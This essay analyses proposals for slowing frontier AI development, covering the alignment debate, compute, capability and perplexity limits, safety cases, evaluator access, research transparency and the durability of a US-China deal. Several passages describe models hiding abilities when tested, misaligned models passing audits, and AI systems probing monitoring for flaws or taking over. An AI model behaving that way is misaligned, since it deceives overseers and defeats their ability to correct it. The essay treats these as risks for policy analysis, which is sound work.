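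Anthropic doesn't expect the approach to work for systems well beyond human level. Such systems would be harder to align with existing methods and might get past the audits in ways no human tester had thought of. Anthropic hopes that automated researchers will have produced something better by then. Even the optimistic view therefore relies on AI doing alignment research and on having time to use the results.

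Kokotajlo doubts that researchers could work out within a few months how to make a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares their values. He points to hidden failures and repeated restarts. He also finds it absurd to expect a solution to such a problem in three months, when most ordinary projects take longer. This second point is more an appeal to common sense than an argument, and someone who expects AI systems to do decades of work in those months needn't accept it. His point about restarts is stronger, because a new training run takes time however fast the researchers think.

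The most pessimistic view is that ten more years of current methods would achieve very little. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people at MIRI expect Plan A to fail before it has trustworthy AI researchers. They think the people in charge would at some point approve systems that only seemed aligned. If that happened, a billion AI researchers like these would make matters worse, since they would produce convincing results much faster than anyone could check them. On this view, extra time would be valuable only if people used it for a different approach, such as the human enhancement that some at MIRI favour.

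Much of this disagreement is about whether people can tell an aligned system from one that merely appears aligned before they have to depend on it. Experiments can partly test this. *Putting up Bumpers* suggests that one team, with full knowledge of the audits, should deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past them. Success would show that the audits are inadequate, but failure would be weaker evidence that they work, because a model can be misaligned in many ways and the team will have tried only a few. A slowdown would give developers time to run many such contests on each generation of models, and repeated failures by the auditors would be a good reason to stop development.

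The 2026 studies fit the optimistic view best for problems that are easy to measure, while Christiano's argument fits the pessimistic view for the rest. Kokotajlo's position, that alignment is solvable but will take years, seems the most reasonable basis for planning. The extra years mean some delay if the optimists are right, but if the pessimists are right, a plan that allows the pause to continue at least leaves time to find that out.

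### What a slowdown might achieve

The author who prefers effort to calendar time estimates the chance of a great future at 95% if the world carries out a ten-year Plan A well, along the path in the scenario. His estimate is 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute limits with no exemption for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. By these estimates, the cruder slowdown adds 30 percentage points over no slowdown, and a well-run Plan A adds another 45.

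These are one person's judgements, and no experiment or historical record supports them. The 95% looks especially high. Lifland's October figures were 42% for Plan A and 10% for a race. The gap is partly because Lifland includes attempts that go badly, while the 95% assumes that the plan goes much as it does in the story. Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A would rule out anything above 85%, unless he too was allowing for poor execution.

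People also disagree about the risk without a slowdown. Christiano thinks that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%. Lifland's estimates for a race at nearly full speed imply 75%. Either figure would justify a large effort to reduce the risk, but there is less to gain from a crude slowdown if the true figure is closer to Christiano's.

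The three estimates are more useful as a ranking than as numbers. The crude slowdown does worse because its regulators can't tell safety research from capabilities research, so they have to limit both. But exempting safety research would give companies another reason to relabel their research as safety work. Most of the benefit this author expects from a well-run slowdown therefore depends on regulators who can judge research in detail. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable if the world does Plan A really well, but he doesn't expect that to happen. He said that, overall, he thinks people won't solve these problems in time.

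## Who sees the evidence and who decides when to go on

Any slowdown has to loosen or end at some point, so a plan that includes one needs a rule for deciding when to proceed. Under Plan A, Washington and Beijing would make that decision each time they raised the capability ceiling. A halt postpones the decision until the halt is due to end. Plans without a slowdown need a rule too, since a company that uses each generation of AI to make the next one safe has to decide whether it trusts the current one enough. If the rule is vague, the people who most want to go ahead will probably be the ones who interpret it.

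A complete rule sets a limit, states what evidence would justify going past it, and names who judges that evidence. Most proposals include only some of these parts.

### Limits on compute and capability

Compute limits are the easiest to enforce, and a regulator can apply them before a training run starts. But a compute limit doesn't include a reason to raise it later. A training run of a given size doesn't become safer just because time passes, and better algorithms make it more dangerous.

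"Effective compute" is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A developer that doubles its chips and halves the compute it needs for a given result has quadrupled its effective compute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes when technical teams should report if the US government takes over frontier development and runs it as a single project. They would report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a specified list.

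In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If a developer's compute grew 3.3-fold and its algorithms improved threefold each year, OpenAI's rule would require tests about every three and a half months and Google DeepMind's about every nine.

Capability thresholds address the danger more directly, but companies have struggled to define them. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, Anthropic had not specified which capabilities would put a model in its next risk level, though it expected its models to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would trigger a response. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a wide margin between the capabilities a team must report and those that would stop the project, so that leaders have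 time to act.

Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so even a well-defined threshold can keep developers from using or releasing the model but not from creating it. The model may also hide some of its abilities if it detects that it is being tested.

### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a test text. Lower scores mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. For a score of 0.76, the number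 is 2.1.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI saw as its scores fell:

| Log-perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
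| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, but OpenAI expects something new |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI much better, but he gave no figure for it. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a projection, not his proposed limit.

Developers can calculate the measure during training without asking the model to perform a task, which would presumably make it harder for the model to hide its ability. The measure reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. For that reason, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, said in a personal capacity that it would be a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

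According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki conceded that perplexity has several limits. Developers train and test on different data, the score does not translate directly into performance on particular tasks, and nobody knows how low it can go. Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model more capable without improving its score.

Reasoning could have a very large effect. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Between those releases, OpenAI's models improved almost entirely through later stages of training. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit just below GPT-4's score, it would have restrained hardly any of that progress.

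Comparing companies' models is difficult even when they use the same test text. Suppose one model divides a file into 1,000 tokens and scores an average of 0.8 per token, where lower is better, while another divides it into 800 longer tokens and averages 1.0. Both predicted the file equally well, but the first appears more capable. A regulator could fix this by dividing each model's total by the number of characters instead. Correcting for training data would be harder, since a company that trains on a lot of code will do better on a test made of code. OpenAI's published scores come from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

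A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman added a condition for going past the first limit. OpenAI now thinks this condition should focus on monitorability, how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. That may be the more useful half of the proposal, because people who can no longer tell what a model is doing can do little to correct it. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say what would happen to a company that crossed a limit.

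### Safety cases

A safety case lets a developer use any evidence that bears on the risk instead of reducing safety to one number. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries, where the argument is about whether a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training as well as release. This matters because harm can occur before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face, when the agents were still in testing.

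OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI thinks it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

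The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's initial guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find weaknesses, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. Live monitors should be able to pause a run automatically. Developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and decide in advance what rate would block further progress. This threshold comes closest to a decision rule, because it commits the company before it sees the results.

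By November, OpenAI required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and another before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. So the final judgement stays within OpenAI and the foundation that controls it.

Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what existing ones may do. At each checkpoint, the project would have to present a safety case, and a team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe. This is a good model for one country, but no legislature could give a board that authority over both the United States and China.

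### How two governments would settle a disagreement

*AI 2040* describes in detail how the two governments would watch each other's compute, but says much less about how they would decide what to allow. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half of a deal.

The essay's main example comes from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. The method could be very lucrative, but it would undermine safety cases that depend on testing a model before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

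The critic objects that international agreements exist partly to replace this sort of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes, so the stronger country does not automatically win. The critic suspects that a tie-breaking rule was left out deliberately, because any rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing. There is also no reason to expect a decision weighted by bargaining power to be wise.

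One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought its choice was best. The AI Futures Project would accept a better procedure if someone proposed a workable one. The author thinks that, until then, letting governments see each other's research and argue case by case would be a significant improvement on the present.

That is probably true, but the critic has found a serious gap. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the United States shut down the World Trade Organization's appeals body in 2019 by blocking new appointments to it. A formal procedure therefore offers limited protection against a powerful member that dislikes the results.

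A more modest fix would specify what happens while the two governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the council acts by consensus, and the restrictions stay in place when its members can't agree. Plan A could similarly require both governments to approve any new kind of training before it began. Each could then abuse its veto to hold back the other's companies, and a deadlock could prolong the slowdown for years. But the disputed work would be on hold while they argued, whereas it would continue if a ban required both to agree.

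### Warnings that people explain away

Another critic argues that better monitoring will not help if the people who read the results don't want to believe them. Plan A's own list of possible failures includes many cases of this, such as regulators who defer to the companies they oversee, officials who approve weak safety cases because they want the project to succeed, and a leader who convinces himself that the time has come to race ahead. The threat of losing compute may deter a government from cheating deliberately, but it does little to stop someone from sincerely misreading ambiguous evidence in his own favour.

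In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

The critic proposes a code of conduct that leaders would adopt before a crisis, committing them to tell the truth even when it hurts them and to repair the harm they cause. A president under pressure probably would not feel bound by it, so procedures seem more promising. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel through which technical staff can object anonymously, with a representative to argue for them. The project would have to resolve each objection, not just record it. She also suggests an emergency channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, the time that critical intelligence took to reach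 the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a president can still dismiss a warning that arrives quickly, and that problem is harder to solve.

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, largely agrees with the critic. It identifies poor decisions by governments and companies as the most worrying failure, and its main remedy is to let far more people see the evidence. If only a few officials could see it, they would have to rely on technical advice from employees of the companies they regulate. Rival companies would gain by exposing a competitor's recklessness, but they would still share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, academics and courts could examine it too.

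Openness would make warnings harder to hide or misrepresent, but it would not oblige anyone to act on them. It therefore works best with rules that a government or company has committed to in advance.

### What outside evaluators can see now

Outsiders currently see little of the evidence. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, METR assessed the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It sent each company a questionnaire and had to make clear how each question related to misalignment. It could ask whether models reasoned in neuralese, but not for a detailed description of how the company trained them. A friend of the blog's author, who works at METR, compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

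Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they liked from the published report. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the material. When they could talk to others in the field, they learned of considerations they had missed.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could follow up on a strange result immediately. Anthropic has committed to admitting them, and Altman also supports giving independent evaluators access, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. But in METR's first such exercise, a single employee spent three weeks at a company and could not tell even his manager how it was going. An evaluator who can't discuss the evidence is limited in much the same way as one who relies on a questionnaire. Companies would therefore need to admit several evaluators and let them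 consult outside experts.

Governments could demand better access, but they have little capacity to use it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, so the American budget comes to about $250,000 per American model. The whole American budget would cover less than eight hours of Anthropic's compute spending at its rate in the first half of 2026.

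China has the opposite problem, because its government has broad authority over technology companies but no specialised central body for testing AI. Many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes that can't force a company to show them anything. Lee and Hedlin want both countries to build up their testing capacity. Under the White House Accord, each American company hires its own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to be too critical, so Lee and Hedlin want an industry body or government agency to choose and pay them instead.

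### Publishing nearly all research

Total research transparency, one of Plan A's four principles, would remove much of the need for special access, because the public could see almost all frontier code, experiments and training runs as soon as they existed.

*AI 2040 transparency plan* describes two kinds of data centre. Ordinary data centres would run approved models and let only the models' answers out. Research centres would handle training and experiments, with American and Chinese monitors making sure that companies logged everything. Nobody, including company staff, could look at the weights directly. Anyone could buy computing time in a research centre and test partly trained models on the same terms as a company's own researchers.

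Research centres would protect the weights by sending out only about one megabyte of data a second, and buyers would bid for shares of that capacity. This is ample for code and written results, but a thief who controlled the whole channel could remove a terabyte, about the size of the largest openly available models, in less than twelve days. However, a public database would hold a copy of everything that left, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else. If he could hide them in only 1% of the traffic, the theft would take more than three years.

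With the logs open, anyone could check whether a company was following the rules. A company that wanted to cheat would have to anticipate every analysis that strangers might run, which is much harder than outwitting a few overworked auditors. Many more alignment researchers could also work with the latest models.

Open research would also weaken the motive to race. A company might now develop neuralese because it fears that a competitor will do so first. If every competitor could immediately copy the method, developing it would reduce the company's ability to monitor its models without giving it an advantage.

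### What openness would give away

The same supplement considers two arrangements that are more secretive. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors from both countries work inside a secure site, and the public sees redacted reports that both sides have approved. Researchers can go home, so they will carry many ideas out in their heads. Under algorithmic security, researchers must stay on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside. People outside learn little more than whether the project may continue.

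One of Plan A's authors estimated how much AI progress a covert project could get under each arrangement and how much of the information relevant to safety decisions would reach the wider world.

| Arrangement | Algorithmic progress leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information reaching outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
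| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The author assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which a thief obtains by stealing the trained weights. The total is therefore half the figure for algorithms plus half the figure for weights. For total research transparency, this is 33.5% plus 5%, or about 38%. The author's table labels the algorithm figures as the share "defended", but this must be a mistake. *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the same figures as shares leaked, and if they were shares defended, the most secretive arrangement would leak the most.

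On these estimates, moving from total to filtered transparency prevents 14 points of leakage but loses 50 points of safety information, which looks like a bad trade unless covert projects are the main danger. The result also depends on how well the rest of Plan A works. If the governments restrained algorithms enough that 80% of progress came from compute, the leaked totals would fall to about 21%, 10% and 3%, and openness would have less of a downside.

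All these figures are rough guesses. The supplement's writers say they are not security experts and would like specialists to make their own estimates. They prefer total transparency because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. This preference seems reasonable if hidden chips are as scarce as they expect, but a much larger covert project would strengthen the case for filtering.

Companies would lose valuable property, and some might have a legal claim to compensation. The table suggests that companies could publish their methods as patents, which everyone could read but rivals could not use for a set period. This would preserve most of the public scrutiny but restore some of the motive to race, since a company could again profit from a better algorithm.

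Safety research might suffer too, because a company that paid for it would help its competitors as much as itself. The same author would rely mainly on large public subsidies to fund it. Another option is to let a company that invents a safety technique use more capable models than its rivals for a while. Subsidies seem safer, because a company that could earn that reward would have a reason to exaggerate how well its technique worked.

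*AI 2040 transparency plan* adds that companies might avoid experiments that could make them look bad, because they could no longer keep the results to a small group. Outside researchers could run many of those experiments themselves, but only if they had the money for computing time and knew what to look for.

The leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose total transparency. Washington would have to make some of the world's most powerful firms reveal their trade secrets, and it would lose much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence therefore predicts a more limited system, closer to filtered transparency, that relies on outside auditors. The public would depend on a fairly small group of people to notice the flaws in each safety case.

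## Whether an agreement between rivals would be made and would last

All these ways of sharing evidence assume that Washington and Beijing have already made a deal. By the end of November 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had offered to slow development. Even one of Plan A's own authors gives a slowdown only an even chance of surviving its first ten years intact.

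### Who would gain from a tie

Agreeing would be easier for China than for the United States. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would give up a chance to win, which makes sense only if its leaders think that winning would probably go badly. Lifland's estimates imply a 75% chance that a race at nearly full speed ends in an AI takeover. A president who believed that would want a deal even if it meant giving up the American lead, while one who put the risk at a few percent might prefer to keep racing.

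In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared danger doesn't settle who ends up ahead. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, shares part of this worry in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If the deal collapsed into a race, China would have far more chips relative to the United States than it has now and would know the best published algorithms.

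This is a serious objection to Plan A's terms but a weaker one to deals in general, because negotiators could look for something in between, such as fixing each country's share of compute. They would have more room to compromise if both governments feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

Neither rival would slow its AI development on trust alone, because the other might gain a permanent advantage by cheating. *Introducing Plan A* therefore says a deal should leave each side better off even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat. AI Frontiers argues that governments could manage without cheat-proof technology if auditors had comprehensive access to the major companies.

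### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Xi Jinping then visited the White House, and the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. (The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

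The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited by the broadcaster VOA (2026). Senior officials mostly contacted each other directly. Bessent said the two sides would work out at their next meeting how to warn each other about safety problems and how to share ways of testing advanced systems. Days before that meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft and smuggling, and China objected to "exclusive groupings". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department also tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

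Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The understanding goes further than a 2024 agreement that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't limit how capable AI may become. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the AI race, in which the United States "must stay ahead".

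Trump's position is unclear. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the summit he also said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, which doesn't suggest that its government wants to slow down either.

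### Hotlines and arms control

An article on the defence-policy site War on the Rocks (2026), written before the Shenzhen meeting, classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid a war that neither wants. Arms control agreements limit what each side may possess or do, and usually include some way to verify and enforce the limits. The September agreements contain no limits, verification or enforcement.

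Direct lines of communication between rivals could still prevent a disaster. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, because of a false intelligence report that AI had generated. Officials are less likely to act on such a report if they can quickly ask the other side what is happening. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973.

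Confidence-building measures are also easy to drop. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement called the Vienna Document. But even that can be useful, because a government that suddenly stops sharing information warns its rivals.

People who hope for a slowdown might see the 2026 talks as a first step towards one. The Cold War gives some support for this, since the first treaty limiting strategic weapons followed the hotline, but the treaty came nine years later. The same gap from September 2026 would end in 2035, when AI in Plan A's story already matches the best human experts.

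### American voters and the president's veto

The American public favours regulation far more than the president does. According to 80,000 Hours, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and Republicans are almost as likely as everyone else to want this. Americans show little resistance to slower progress in these answers, but a voter who wants safety rules at home may still oppose letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

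The November election went badly for the president's party. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. 80,000 Hours thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth largest cause of the backlash, so the result is weak evidence of a mandate on AI.

A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, including four Republicans if every Democrat supports it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. That would require eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives, or roughly a quarter of the party in each chamber. 80,000 Hours thinks an AI bill could get 60 votes in the Senate, but that getting enough votes to override a veto would currently force Congress to weaken the rules until they did little.

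Congress could also attach funding for AI testing to the annual defence bill, which a president can hardly veto. It could refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it rejects, or make company staff answer questions under oath. Some narrower measures might pass with large majorities, such as a rule that companies must protect their model weights from Chinese theft before they train anything more powerful.

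80,000 Hours argues that stronger export controls would help the United States if it later wanted a treaty. That is plausible, because the United States could offer to relax them. But the controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and inspectors would find those chips harder to count. Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to do without them.

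The president, not Congress, would have to negotiate a deal with Beijing, and a treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it just as easily, as when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal.

80,000 Hours expects that only an event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face would change Trump's mind or produce a veto-proof majority. It recommends drafting good laws now, because after such an event legislators would have little time to think and might just want to punish the companies. After the Shenzhen summit, Representative Yassamin Ansari was already calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Otherwise, the best chance of a deal may come with the next president in January 2029. The deal in Plan A's story also happens in 2029, but 80,000 Hours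 thinks AI systems could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027.

### How long a deal might last

In a supplement to *AI 2040*, one of Plan A's authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years. A co-author estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the deal or come close enough to force the other side to act. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, say more confidently that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

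A deal with the same risk *r* every year survives ten years with probability (1 − *r*)¹⁰. Setting this to one half, to match the 50% estimate, gives a yearly risk of about 6.7%. The same method gives about 2.2% a year for the covert project.

| Length of the deal | Chance that it holds | Chance that it holds and no covert project overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 71% | 63% |
| 10 years | 50% | 40% |
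| 25 years | 18% | 10% |
| 50 years | 3% | 1% |

The last column is probably somewhat too pessimistic because it treats the two dangers as independent. Discovering a covert project is one way a deal might break down, so the two estimates overlap.

The co-author concludes from his colleague's 50% estimate that a halt is worse than Plan A. That estimate applies to any international slowdown, so the difference presumably comes from how long each must last. A 25-year halt would have an even chance of lasting only if the yearly risk of collapse were about 2.7%, compared with the 6.7% that the estimate implies. Supporters of a halt can answer that its collapse would do less damage because fewer chips would have accumulated by then.

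A constant risk is a simplifying assumption. The risk might fall as officials on both sides got used to working together, or rise as hidden chips became more useful. It would probably jump at changes of leadership in the United States and in China, where Xi Jinping, born in 1953, would be 86 at the start of 2040.

The history of nuclear arms control gives some reason for optimism. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) points out that arms control survived every crisis and change of leadership in Washington and Moscow for more than five decades. The group campaigns for arms control treaties, but the last of them, New START, did work for years after it took effect in 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. The Quincy Institute notes that both countries met the limits by the 2018 deadline even as their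 relations worsened.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Around that time, Ifft, in an essay on what should follow the treaty, worried that the two sides would "fritter away" their remaining three years, and they did. Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), did not take up the offer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without either side withdrawing from it. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this particular failure by leaving out an end date.

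Two older treaties lasted longer. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after thirty years and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after thirty-one. With New START's fifteen years, the three treaties operated for a combined 76 years before ending, a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, an agreement would have about a two-thirds chance of lasting ten years and a little over a one-third chance of lasting 25. Three cases prove very little, and this count leaves out treaties that never took effect, but it suggests that the 50% estimate is not wildly pessimistic.

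An agreement on AI may be harder to make and keep than one on nuclear weapons, however. Each nuclear power kept enough weapons to retaliate, so a country that cheated by hiding a few warheads would have gained almost nothing. A country that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

### Dry tinder

A nuclear treaty can also collapse without leaving the world much worse off than before it was signed. If Plan A collapsed, the world might be much worse off because of the chips that had piled up in the meantime, which people who work on the plan call "dry tinder".

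Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's figures to calculate how much growth in compute would speed up a later race. The calculation assumes that compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table assumes an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| If the deal fails in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
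|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 15 hours |

The last row extrapolates a long way from a rough rule. If just one-twentieth of the work could not go faster with more chips, the explosion would still take at least 18 days. A government that needs longer than that to notice what is happening and agree on a response could still respond too late.

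Unused algorithms add to the problem. Under Plan A, governments would ban published methods they considered too dangerous, and a country that left the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, so governments would have more projects to watch. A government that feared a rival could reach superintelligence within weeks might be tempted to break the deal first.

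Whether this makes a failed slowdown worse than none depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. Forethought gives two extreme cases. If an ordinary intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, enormous numbers of chips could be built during a slowdown, and its collapse could then cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

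Most estimates lie somewhere between these cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown has a 10% risk of catastrophe if it holds and a 90% risk if it fails, and that each outcome is equally likely. The overall risk is then 50%, which is much lower than the 75% that Lifland's estimates imply for a race, but no better than the roughly 50% that Christiano gives for AI built as quickly and easily as possible. Someone who thinks a race has a 10% risk should reject such a slowdown. Optimists about alignment already have the least reason to want a slowdown, and its collapse would raise the risk furthest above what they expect from a race.

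### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to prevent the United States and China from using the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down. Each country would be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. American chips would stop working unless China regularly sent them encrypted messages to continue, and Chinese chips would depend on messages from the United States in the same way.

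As a backup to the deal, Plan A would have the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, neither country could hope to defend its sites, so each would wreck its own chips before the rival arrived. 80,000 Hours describes this as a way to destroy the chips without bloodshed instead of triggering a third world war. One of Plan A's authors thinks that sites farther from the rival would be more dangerous, because the owner might fight for them and win, or the rival might decide that they weren't worth attacking.

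Each country would also keep a reserve of chips that the other could not interfere with. The reserves would preserve the balance from before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. Countries could add to the reserves anything that would make a later race safer, such as models built with expensive precautions and chips that could run only those models.

The arrangement has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the superpowers limited their own defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other's missiles. But missiles sit unused in peacetime, whereas these data centres would run much of the economy. An American president would have to put them within reach of the Chinese army and let the Chinese government stop them by staying silent. In November 2026, the US government was trying to prevent Chinese companies from even renting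 advanced chips abroad. Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree to host sites that a neighbour might destroy.

Even if the two countries accepted the arrangement, the threat would still have to work when one of them broke the deal. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the explosion might already be over. The violator could also copy its model weights and new algorithms to a safe place before it lost the data centres, and it might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the monitoring. Forethought suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse that kind of work.

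A country planning to break the agreement could disable the remote switches in advance and fly in troops to protect its data centres. Keeping each country's armed forces far from its own data centres would help. A third strong power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be near the United States and some near China, so the United States could no longer destroy them all by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

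Forethought worries most that the cheated country would decide not to retaliate. Suppose China discovers that the United States has broken the deal. If China destroys the American data centres, it will lose its own too, so it may prefer to keep them and join the race. Fear of retaliation stops countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here the same fear would discourage China from carrying out the punishment on which the deal depends.

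The reserves make this worse for China. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. After mutual destruction, only the reserves would remain, at a ratio of ten to one. The reserves might persuade Washington to sign, but they also give Beijing a reason to hold back, and Washington may guess this. Destruction would still serve Beijing's interests if it believed that a fast explosion would end in an AI takeover, but both governments would have to keep believing this through every change of leader.

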